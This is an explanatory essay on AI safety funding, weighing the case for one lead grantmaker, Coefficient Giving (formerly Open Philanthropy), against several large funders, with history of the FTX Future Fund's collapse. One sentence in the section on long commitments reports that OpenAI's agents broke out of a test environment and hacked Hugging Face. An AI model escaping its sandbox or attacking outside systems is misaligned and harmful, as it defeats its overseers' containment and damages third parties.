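# Whether the argument for concentrated AI safety funding survives new money entering the field

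## How one funder came to lead AI safety

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. This work takes place in the companies that build AI, nonprofit research groups, universities, think tanks and government bodies. The nonprofit part depends mostly on grants, and for most of the field's history the bulk of the grant money has come through one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

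Some people in AI safety think having one leading funder served the field well. They argue that a young field has few people who can tell a promising project from a poor one, and that it benefits from a single coordinator. Others think the arrangement left researchers too dependent on one organisation's judgement. Both views formed when the field had little money and few funders.

### Who pays for what

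A grant involves a donor who provides the money, a grantmaker who decides which projects receive it, and a grantee who does the work. One organization can be both donor and grantmaker, but the largest donors in AI safety let someone else choose the projects, and one grantmaker may serve many donors.

Staff at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, look for projects or read proposals, talk to the people behind them and recommend a sum. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator, according to the grantmaker's 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving approved a first $10 million for a new institute, meant to draw top mathematicians into safety work, 12 days after the first conversation.

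The money goes mainly to salaries, then to offices, equipment and compute (time on the specialised chips that run AI experiments). In the grant data behind *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, the median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety is about $257,000, but a few large grants to established organisations raise the average to $1.67 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backs individuals and very small projects, has a median grant of $25,000. Some grants pay for a named project, while others are "general support", which the grantee can spend as it sees fit. An "exit grant" is a last payment meant to support a grantee while it finds other backers.

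Safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind mostly don't need this funding, since their employers pay them out of company budgets. The same survey put the safety spending of those three companies and a smaller one, Conjecture, at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This was a crude estimate that multiplied the size of each safety team by an average salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. It probably missed much of the compute bill, and the companies have grown enormously since, so the true figure today must be far higher. The dispute over concentrated funding concerns people outside the companies, who can check and criticise the companies' work only as long as somebody else pays them.

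### From junior partner to main funder

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in August 2015. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records the amount as $1,186,000. The money went towards a research competition that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was already running. The competition planned to award about $6 million, and Elon Musk had put up $10 million for the wider programme, so Open Philanthropy was a much smaller funder than Musk.

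Within a year Musk, the senior partner, had moved on and was putting time and money into OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why it would make AI risk a major priority. He saw at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world on the scale of the industrial revolution within 20 years. Apart from Musk, he knew of no private funder of similar size working on AI risk, and government funders were interested but seemed to work under heavy constraints. Open Philanthropy picks its causes partly by how neglected they are, so the lack of other funders was a reason to enter the field. Karnofsky wasn't sure of finding very large grants to make that year, and the scarce resource was senior staff time.

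In 2016, Open Philanthropy granted $5.5 million to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The grant was Open Philanthropy's largest in the field at the time, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which also lists the Future of Life Institute and Britain's Leverhulme Trust among the center's backers.

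Funding grew unevenly after that. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of the 107 AI grants then in the organisation's public database, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and found a rise of about $9 million a year in 2020 dollars. The line explained only 40% of the variation, as expected when a few large grants can greatly change a year's total. Extended to 2025, it projected $105 million. Open Philanthropy committed $351 million that year, and although the two totals don't count quite the same things, the projection was still far too low.

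According to the funding survey, Open Philanthropy granted about $46 million for AI safety in 2023, part of a running total of about $336 million. The survey also found roughly $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. On those figures the field had a dominant funder and a fairly close second, which doesn't quite match how either side of the argument usually pictures it.

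The public figures for Open Philanthropy are too low, though. The survey counted $63.6 million in grants that Open Philanthropy published for 2024, while Coefficient Giving's own figure for that year is $168 million committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). The gap is partly because the larger figure covers more kinds of work and because a commitment can run over several years. But the grants database also lags. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a tally of giving by funders linked to effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money), had to raise its Open Philanthropy totals to allow for grants that the organisation would publish late or never.

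The funder's share of 2024 funding depends on which figure is used for it. $63.6 million is 57% of the survey's $111.2 million total for all funders. Replacing it with $168 million, while leaving the other funders' totals unchanged, raises the share to about 78%. That is probably somewhat too high, because the $168 million figure has a broader scope than the other funders' totals. The actual share is likely between the two.

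### The second funder that failed

A second funder with money on the same scale had arrived once before. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged to give away a fortune that was at one point worth more than $22 billion on paper. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that it planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million.

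Most of that went to causes other than AI. The funding survey estimates that about $32 million reached AI safety projects between February and August, which is still about 70% of what it records for Open Philanthropy in all of 2023.

The fund also tried regranting, which spreads one donor's funding decisions among many people. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* notes that large funders "aren't always aware of the best opportunities". The fund therefore gave 21 part-time grantmakers their own budgets, typically from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend over about six months on projects they chose themselves.

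The Future Fund gave the field a second large source of money but added less independent judgment. Both it and Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism and backed many of the same causes. Kahn noted that $15 million of the fund's money went to Longview, a philanthropic adviser whose advisers included the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who also advised the fund.

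The FTX Future Fund had access to Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune for about nine months. Its team resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The staff wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would be unable to honour many committed grants (Fortune, 2022).

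Grantees now faced both lost funding and clawbacks. A Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute described researchers at top universities who had lost funds they were counting on, and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to. In a clawback, the estate that gathers a bankrupt company's remaining assets for its creditors demands back money the company gave away before it failed. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a note from Open Philanthropy's legal team on the findings of a court-appointed examiner. That total includes charities outside AI safety.

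The damage to each grantee depended largely on its other funders. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research nonprofit, had received $1.25 million from FTX. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would return the money and called the decision "particularly straightforward", because it hadn't spent most of the grant and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. It added that the decision was harder for groups that had already spent the money and had weaker prospects for raising more.

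The Center for AI Safety, a research and fieldbuilding nonprofit, fared worse. It had received $6.5 million from FTX, and in October 2023 the exchange's new managers went to court for information about the payments (PYMNTS, *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*). Its other large funder, Open Philanthropy, had given it $5.16 million in November 2022, the month FTX failed (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). But in the same month as the court request, Open Philanthropy made what it labelled an exit grant, with about one year of operating money, according to the copy of the record in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*.

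Effective Ventures, the legal home of several effective altruism organisations, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. *EV updates*, its announcement of the settlement in late 2023, also set out a plan to turn its projects into separate legal entities, saying that the past year had made the disadvantages of centralisation much clearer. The two-year deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that American grantees were then safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline.

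### A new name and the same main donors

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy was again the only very large grantmaker in the field, and it began to look for more donors. On 18 November 2025 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving. It changed its name partly because outsiders confused it with Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving 2025, *The story behind our new name*).

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are separate but very close organisations. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, whose staff find and recommend the grants. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled that she was glad people were working on AI safety but did not fully share their sense of urgency. That changed as she watched AI progress and trusted the colleagues closest to it. So for years she funded the work even though the grantmaking staff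 were more convinced of it than she was. The field has depended on one rich couple's money, but the judgement behind the grants was largely their staff's.

Other donors gave more than $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. These donations seem to have done little to change who pays for AI safety, because The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that outside donors had put their money mostly into global health.

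### Three things people mean by concentration

Some people judge how concentrated funding is by counting grantmakers, but that makes the field look more varied than it was. The survey's list for 2024 names eight sources of AI safety grants. However, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and $5 million of a $20 million safety programme at the US National Science Foundation.

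Others mean the share of the money that the largest grantmakers allocate. The 57% and 78% figures for 2024 are estimates of that share.

The pressing question for a grantee is whether it could survive losing its main funder. ARC could do without FTX. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is far more dependent. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, the chief executive, whether safety infrastructure such as Redwood would exist without philanthropic funding, and Berger said it clearly would not. Some funders deliberately limit dependence. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, for instance, cap their support for GiveWell at 20% of its operating expenses.

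If grantees have no income besides grants, a funder's share of the field's money equals the average fraction of grantees' budgets that it supplies, weighted by budget size. A funder that supplies 78% of the money therefore cannot limit itself to 20% of every grantee's budget. But grantees can depend on one funder even when no funder has a large share of the field. If ten funders each supplied a tenth of the money, each could still be the sole backer of its own grantees, and those grantees would be in trouble if their funder left.

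New money could therefore reduce one kind of concentration without changing another, and it is coming from three sources. Governments, including those of Britain and the United States, have set up publicly funded institutes that test advanced AI and research its safety. Founders and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI hold very valuable shares and are likely to give some of them away, while the OpenAI Foundation has begun to plan grants. Philanthropists outside the AI companies are also taking an interest, often through existing grantmakers.

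Coefficient Giving is also growing, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to work that received $168 million in 2024. The argument for a single lead funder dates from a time when Karnofsky saw no other funder of that size. Does it still hold as funding grows?

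## The case for one expert funder in the lead

Defenders of concentrated AI safety funding now argue that one expert grantmaker should lead, with other funders around it. Hardly anyone still argues for a single funder. Coefficient Giving doesn't want to be the only funder, and its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is a public appeal for other philanthropists to join the field.

The lead funder needn't own most of the money. At the time of that appeal, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and it mostly left them to make their own grants instead of pooling their money in a central fund. Many donors can therefore join the field while a small group still picks, or at least recommends, most of the projects.

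Defenders have made the case piecemeal, in forum comments, a hiring post and Coefficient Giving's letters. The fullest exchange was in April 2022, when MathiasKB (2022) complained in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* that about a dozen people in effective altruism were giving out hundreds of millions of dollars. The thread covered every cause the movement supports, and the FTX Future Fund was still making grants. Together, these sources contain six premises.

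### What a lead funder can do

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit then about a month old, in what it calls its largest AI safety grant. The grant is around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI at its launch, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its founders think AI companies mostly react to bad behaviour after it appears. They want theoretical reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in testing will still behave well in conditions nobody can control, such as long real-world tasks. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, they admit that they know of no single method that is highly likely to provide this assurance, so they plan to pursue several at once and use AI systems for much of the research.

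Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads the organisation. Before that, he helped develop the training of models on human feedback while at OpenAI and DeepMind. Some of his colleagues from the institute came with him, and they teamed up with Timaeus, a small nonprofit that uses a branch of pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff two years after starting.

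*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in only six weeks. Resolution gets a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well hiring goes and how much compute it needs. The base includes a small budget that Resolution can pass on to other alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving is the only funder at the start, though Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources later.

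This grant is bigger than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and bigger than the $111.2 million that the funding survey found from all AI safety funders in 2024. Nobody knows yet whether the research will work, but it's hard to see who else in the field two years earlier could have paid for a new organisation of this size so quickly.

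### 1. Few people can judge safety projects

Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and vet projects for them. He added that when a strong candidate turns down a job at Coefficient Giving, the job often goes unfilled rather than to someone slightly worse. The post was a recruitment advertisement, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, and some commenters blamed the vacancies on an unreasonably high hiring bar.

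Charles He, who defended centralised grantmaking in the 2022 thread, used chess to explain why expert judgement is scarce. A player rated 1800 can beat him, a 2400 can beat that player, and a 2800 can beat them all, and he couldn't follow their games even if they explained every move. He thought the best experts in a field can likewise see things about a project that other people can't. A subject like malaria might have only about 50 such experts, so a thousand grantmakers consulting the same 50 would learn little more than a few grantmakers would.

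Linda Linsefors replied that chess players become experts because they get good feedback, while people who fund work on long-term risks must rely on proxies. This is a fair objection to the chess analogy, but she also accepted that general ability and relevant knowledge help a lot where nobody is a true expert, which is most of what the premise requires.

New money strengthens this premise. Muehlhauser expects a newly hired AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, giving away $1 billion a year takes 10 to 33 grantmakers, and $10 billion takes 100 to 333. If the number of capable grantmakers grows more slowly than the money, donors will wait, fund projects that nobody has examined properly, or rely on a funder that already employs such people.

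Scarcity alone doesn't show that these people should all work in one place, since ten funders could each employ a few. It favors concentration because beginners need experienced managers to train them. Muehlhauser said that several of his colleagues came straight from university or graduate school and moved a great deal of money within 18 months, but that he can only take on so many beginners before he needs more experienced managers. A new funder starts with no such managers and has to recruit them from elsewhere.

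Jack Lewars, an adviser to major donors, wants several large grantmakers, but he expects that starting them will set off a talent war. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), he concedes that the new organisations may simply poach staff from the existing ones. In the short run, that would spread the same people across more organisations. Over several years, it might increase the number of skilled staff if each organisation trained its own beginners.

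### 2. A lead funder learns from its grants and sees what others can't

Muehlhauser claims that Coefficient Giving's staff have more experience with AI safety grantmaking than anyone else. They have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and seen the results. They also have what he calls "special funder access" to information that grantees share about themselves with funders but wouldn't publish.

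When a commenter brought up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes people on for a month or two to choose its grants, Muehlhauser said he knew specific things about some of its recent grantees that made him doubt them. He wondered whether its grantmakers would have made the same choices with more time and context.

Charles He similarly argued that nobody hires from a LinkedIn profile, because it leaves out so much that matters about a candidate, and that a funder about to put millions into a new institution should know its founders very well. Three to five close colleagues can share frank opinions about someone much more easily than a group of 100.

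A funder that has watched a programme grow has a better basis for its next decision than a newcomer reading the same application. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is a good example. It was a side project of some students when Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites MATS's report that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving chose this example, though, and a fair test would also include its early grants that failed.

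Coefficient Giving also has little experience with very large grants. Most of its AI and biosecurity grants over $20 million were made in 2026, so hardly any have had time to succeed or fail. Its staff know a lot about seeding small groups but much less about what happens when a research nonprofit suddenly gets $160 million, the kind of grant that new money makes more common.

With more funders, private information would be scattered, because each funder would hear mainly from its own grantees. Experienced staff would also move between funders. Coefficient Giving lost three of its longest-serving AI strategists in 2025, and TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation hired away another of their colleagues to run its work on AI for disease prevention.

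But a lone funder rarely finds out what would have become of the projects it turned down. Linsefors noted that when there are several grantmakers, one of them sometimes sees a project it rejected succeed or fail with someone else's money. Funders can also make up for some of the scattering by talking to each other. Larks, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had passed over particular applicants.

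### 3. Projects complement one another, so someone should see the whole

The value of one safety project can depend on which others exist, as Resolution's founders illustrate with their own work. The mathematics that Timaeus uses might show when in training an intervention most influences a model, but not what the model should learn. Irving's group studied how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. That work could show what a model should learn, but such supervision runs into trouble unless people understand what the model is likely to learn. Each line of work is therefore worth more if somebody funds the other.

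A funder that considers each application separately may miss such links, and it can't fund an organisation that nobody has proposed. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research. Muehlhauser said that, for new organisations, his staff identify an important gap, look for a strong founder and help that person start quickly. In May 2026 his list of gaps included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Another Coefficient Giving grantmaker said a colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security, which Heron's new programmes now address.

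This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to make time for it. Berger, its chief executive, wrote in his letter that many of its best grants came about only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organisation. He also warned that a funder can fall into the trap of thinking it has all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. Grantees often know their own corner of the field better than the funder does.

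More money means more projects to coordinate. Ten projects make 45 pairs that might help or duplicate each other, and 100 projects make 4,950. An overview of the field becomes more useful as the field grows, but also harder for any one organisation to get.

When there are several grantmakers, none has an overview of the field unless they share information. Lewars points out that two grantmakers sometimes unintentionally make large grants to the same organisation. They can also both leave a gap open because each assumes the other will fill it. Stefan Schubert, who wrote an early reply in the 2022 thread, noted that a field's coordination depends on how much its funders communicate as well as on how many there are. A funder can get the information it needs for an overview from other funders without controlling their money.

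Resolution offers another way round the problem because it put two complementary teams in one organisation. Its founders argued that if separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have time for very few exchanges. If they are right, a large grantee can do some of the coordinating that people expect of a lead funder, although Resolution itself needed a lead funder to pay for it.

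### 4. Some grants do harm, and one careful funder makes fewer of them

A safety grant can make matters worse. For example, research meant to make AI safer may help companies build more powerful systems, or a clumsy campaign may put politicians off a good policy.

Schubert argued that spreading out the funding makes harmful grants more likely because of the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each act alone, the one that most overestimates a project decides whether it goes ahead. If five funders see a harmful proposal and four turn it down, the fifth can still pay for it. With a sole funder, the project goes ahead only if that funder misjudges it.

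Schubert claimed only that people shouldn't dismiss relatively centralised funding too soon, and he thought the risk varied with the cause and the type of project. MathiasKB, who had started the thread to criticise centralised funding, agreed that the curse was a great argument for keeping funding central in many areas. Another commenter wanted more grantmakers in fields such as global health and farmed animal welfare, but not in AI safety or biosecurity, where they thought the curse was more dangerous. Lewars calls the objection "real and serious" and finds it particularly concerning in AI safety, a concession that carries some weight because it comes from an opponent.

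The philosopher Michael Plant replied to Schubert that the curse covers only one kind of mistake. A central funder also turns down good projects, and then nobody pays for them. Neither had evidence on which mistake is worse.

Another commenter in the thread doubted that a central funder could stop much, because someone with a fashionable AI project can often find a rich backer outside the movement. The premise therefore holds best for projects that only a specialist funder would consider.

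The case also depends on the leader being careful, and even careful funders make mistakes. One reply to Muehlhauser said Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Rapid growth leaves less time for care. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, partly so that each grantmaker can handle more grants. Julian Hazell, whom it had hired as a grantmaker, wrote in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, AI safety grantmakers were demanding less rigorous investigations than a year earlier.

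Something like the unilateralist's curse can arise even inside a single organisation. The most optimistic of Coefficient Giving's many investigators now typically has to persuade only one colleague to get a grant approved. Extra money can therefore lead to more harmful grants even without new funders, because more people at the lead funder can approve grants and its bigger budget lets it fund projects it would once have refused. New funders add to the risk, by an amount that depends on how independently they judge projects.

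### 5. Large, long commitments need a deep pocket

A nonprofit can't hire a senior researcher away from a secure job with money that runs out in a year. Several people left the UK AI Security Institute to join Resolution, and Daniel Murfet, another founder, had already given up a tenured post in mathematics to lead research at Timaeus. The founders wanted $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if they could show that AI systems were speeding up the research. They expected one large organisation to raise this much money more easily than several small ones.

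Existing groups also benefit from long commitments. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Epoch grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch over the previous four years. Redwood had already received about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW. The following summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. A group that depended on a series of short grants might not have had someone like Redwood's chief scientist available.

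A funder's deep expertise is only useful if its money lasts, and the FTX Future Fund's did not. TNW raises a newer version of this worry, that much of the expected new money is in shares of the AI companies whose systems the grantees examine. If those shares fell, the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink just when scrutiny was more needed. Good Ventures' fortune came from Facebook, which offers some protection, though less if much of it is still in shares of Facebook's parent, Meta, which also develops AI.

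Good Ventures is willing to plan years ahead. In global health, it and Coefficient Giving have committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028, as Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*. AI safety grantees have no commitment on that scale, but they are funded by the same donors.

New money weakens this premise more than any of the others, since it could bring in more funders able to make very large grants. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, although only some of that is for safety. Smaller funders can also join together, and three of them could have split Resolution's $160 million. But a group would find it hard to match the six-week timeline, because each funder would want to look into the project and might hold back until the others had committed. There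 is still a case for one funder that can pay the whole sum when a very large grant has to be made fast, even if others take a share later.

### 6. One grantmaker costs less to run and to apply to

Every grantmaker needs lawyers, accountants and managers, so splitting the same money among several grantmakers duplicates those costs. Berger's letter reports that Coefficient Giving moves more money and makes more grants per staff member than is usual among philanthropies of roughly its size with available data. The few that move much more money per staff member tend to pass it on to other grantmakers, which then need staff of their own. Lewars accepts that a field loses efficiencies of scale when several organisations, rather than one, move the same total amount of money.

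Having several funders also takes more of applicants' time. MathiasKB noted that hundreds of people had spent considerable time on applications to the FTX Future Fund's first round. If each funder has its own form, an applicant who needs three of them does much of that work three times. MathiasKB, however, thought it inefficient that more funders weren't reading the applications people had already written. A common application form would address both problems.

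It isn't clear how much of the saving comes from having one funder. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post argued that a grantmaker's legal risk and running costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size. If that is right, the saving comes from making bigger grants, and a second funder that also made big grants would spend about as much on running costs per dollar given as the first.

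The remaining argument is the fixed cost of another organisation, which matters less as the field grows. Suppose a second grantmaker added $10 million a year in fixed costs. That would be about 6% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024, but less than 1% of what it expects to commit in 2026.

Grantmakers' time is different, because more money doesn't make it more plentiful. When two funders investigate the same grantee, they spend roughly twice the hours, and if skilled grantmakers are the scarce resource, some other project has to wait. The second funder can save those hours by relying on the first one's investigation, but then both funders' grants depend on a single assessment.

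## The case for several large funders

In July 2026, Lewars asked readers to imagine two versions of 2027. In one, Coefficient Giving has doubled in size. In the other, it has not grown, but a second organisation of the same size works alongside it. The field has the same amount of money either way, and the difference is who decides where it goes. Lewars prefers the second version and thinks it is worth the extra cost of running two organisations.

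He discloses his conflicts of interest and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises donors who give up to nine figures a year, and donors who spread their money around need more advice than donors who send it all to one place. He also manages a global health fund that gives away about $3 million a year, and he would like it to give far more. Many of his examples come from global health, where GiveWell's position is a bit like Coefficient Giving's in AI safety.

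### What goes wrong with one dominant funder

Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. A town's only big employer, for example, can pay low wages because its workers have nowhere else to go. Lewars thinks nonprofits that rely on Coefficient Giving are in a similar position. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" If they then drop the idea, they never apply, so there is no rejected grant to examine and the harm is very hard to measure.

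He considers a grantee dependent if nobody else could become its main backer after its largest funder left. He says this is often the case, and that in AI safety Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. That claim would have been wrong in 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about two-thirds as much as Coefficient Giving, but Coefficient Giving has grown so fast since then that the claim may be right now.

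Lewars also expects several able people in separate organisations to catch more mistakes than the same people in one office. The best evidence comes from the dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, which admitted in its 2025 appeal for more funders that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a much smaller pooled fund, had already been backing such research on its own judgement, which Coefficient Giving said it was glad of. The small fund couldn't have covered the whole gap, but some researchers got money because a second grantmaker disagreed with the first.

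A dominant funder is also a single point of failure, as grantees learned on a smaller scale when FTX collapsed. Suppose any funder has a 2% chance each year of collapsing or leaving the field. A field with one funder then has a 2% chance each year of losing all its funding. With two equal funders whose risks are independent, that chance falls to 0.04%, while the chance of losing half rises to about 3.9%. The average loss is the same, but with two funders, at least one is nearly always left to make emergency grants. Much of this benefit disappears if both funders' wealth is in AI company shares, or if one scandal could discredit them both.

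Lewars also argues that no funder suits every size of grant. A $100 million grant and a $100,000 seed grant need different levels of checking, deadlines and tolerance for failure. He reports that small global health charities wait a long time for GiveWell's decision while their money runs out. This is a good argument for specialist small funders, but it does little to support his preferred version of 2027, because a second Coefficient Giving would presumably have the same trouble with small grants as the first.

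Finally, a dominant funder strongly influences which causes and organisations anyone evaluates at all, because smaller funders usually follow its assessments. It may also influence which other funders exist. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong and is one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics, said in 2024 that it had declined to support his work on two grantmaking programmes and had discouraged him from doing it. He intended one of them, Lightspeed Grants, to help donors other than Tallinn give money away. Habryka acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might reasonably have thought Tallinn was better placed to pay for this. Moskovitz replied that he regretted any such discouragement and that "we both want more diversified funding for these causes".

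### Why a handful and not hundreds

Lewars expects the new foundations to have a difficult start. Besides poaching staff, they may hire from the same small pool of like-minded people, which would add organisations but hardly any new points of view. He answers that plenty of talented people have no connection with effective altruism, and that about 260,000 aid professionals recently lost their jobs. Those professionals would help global health more than AI safety, because most of them would have to learn about AI safety first.

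He also concedes that new foundations will make worse grants at first, and that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell can probably spend money better today than anyone else in their fields. He sees this as a short-term loss for a long-term gain. But he also argues that money shouldn't wait in a queue at an overloaded grantmaker, partly because many people in and around the AI companies expect very powerful systems soon. If they are right, a foundation that starts in 2027 may still be learning how to make good grants when the companies make their most important decisions. The case for a second big funder in AI safety is therefore stronger if AI progress is slower than many of the field's donors expect.

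The unilateralist's curse is the objection that worries Lewars most, but he thinks it counts against a crowd of funders, not a few large, professional ones. He expects Coefficient Giving to have fewer than fifteen real peers, since there isn't enough money for a hundred funders of that size. These might include a foundation for each of Anthropic's co-founders and much larger versions of Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Fifteen funders can compare notes before they act, while a lone funder has no equal who might talk it out of a mistake.

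Lewars has a rough rule for when a field should diversify, though he admits it isn't a developed model. Small funds need to grow or merge before they can achieve much. Once a funder gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, spreading the money among several funders becomes defensible, and at billions a year it becomes essential. By this rule, concentration in AI safety was sensible in 2016, open to question by 2024 and close to indefensible in 2026, when Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion. Lewars can therefore accept much of the old argument for a single funder and still reject it now. He doesn't want Coefficient Giving to shrink, and he advises donors to keep using it while helping other grantmakers grow.

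### What one main donor leaves unfunded

In its October 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving said that it can typically point outside donors to grants it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. The comparison is with roughly the weakest grants that Good Ventures still funds, not with its average grant.

Grants this good can go unfunded only if Good Ventures passes them up for reasons other than merit. One such reason is that its donors have limited attention. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of areas, worth less than 5% of its yearly giving, and would by default take on no new causes in the near term. It said that expanding quickly had "stretched us too thin", and its leaders wanted fewer strategies that they felt more committed to. Good Ventures said that the grantees' work was still valuable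 and that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff.

Those staff had wanted to explore research on digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally), but Good Ventures decided against funding it. Many readers assumed the couple feared bad publicity. Moskovitz objected that this was too narrow an explanation, and said he wanted other funders to bring "shared responsibility and energy to engage with decision making, persuading, defending".

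Political preferences can also limit what a large funder supports. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, though the boundaries were fuzzy. A commenter in the same discussion said donors are entitled to such preferences, but that one so important to a field should say plainly what it won't fund so that people can plan their careers. Good Ventures loosened its restrictions in October 2025, agreeing to consider work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre policy work.

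Some gaps would remain even if Good Ventures were willing to fund everything. Conservative groups benefit from visibly conservative donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from European donors. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post written after Good Ventures' exits, said that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. It also noted that foundations can't contribute to political campaigns.

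Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees also limit how much they will take from any one source. If a group insists that Good Ventures supply no more than half its budget, each dollar from someone else allows Good Ventures to add another. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal dollar does 1 unit of good, and a dollar to this group does 2. An outside dollar does 2 units directly and moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth 2, so it adds 3 in all. More generally, if a dollar to the group does *k* units, the outside dollar adds 2*k* − 1. Values of *k* between 1.5 and 3 would account for the whole range from two to five.

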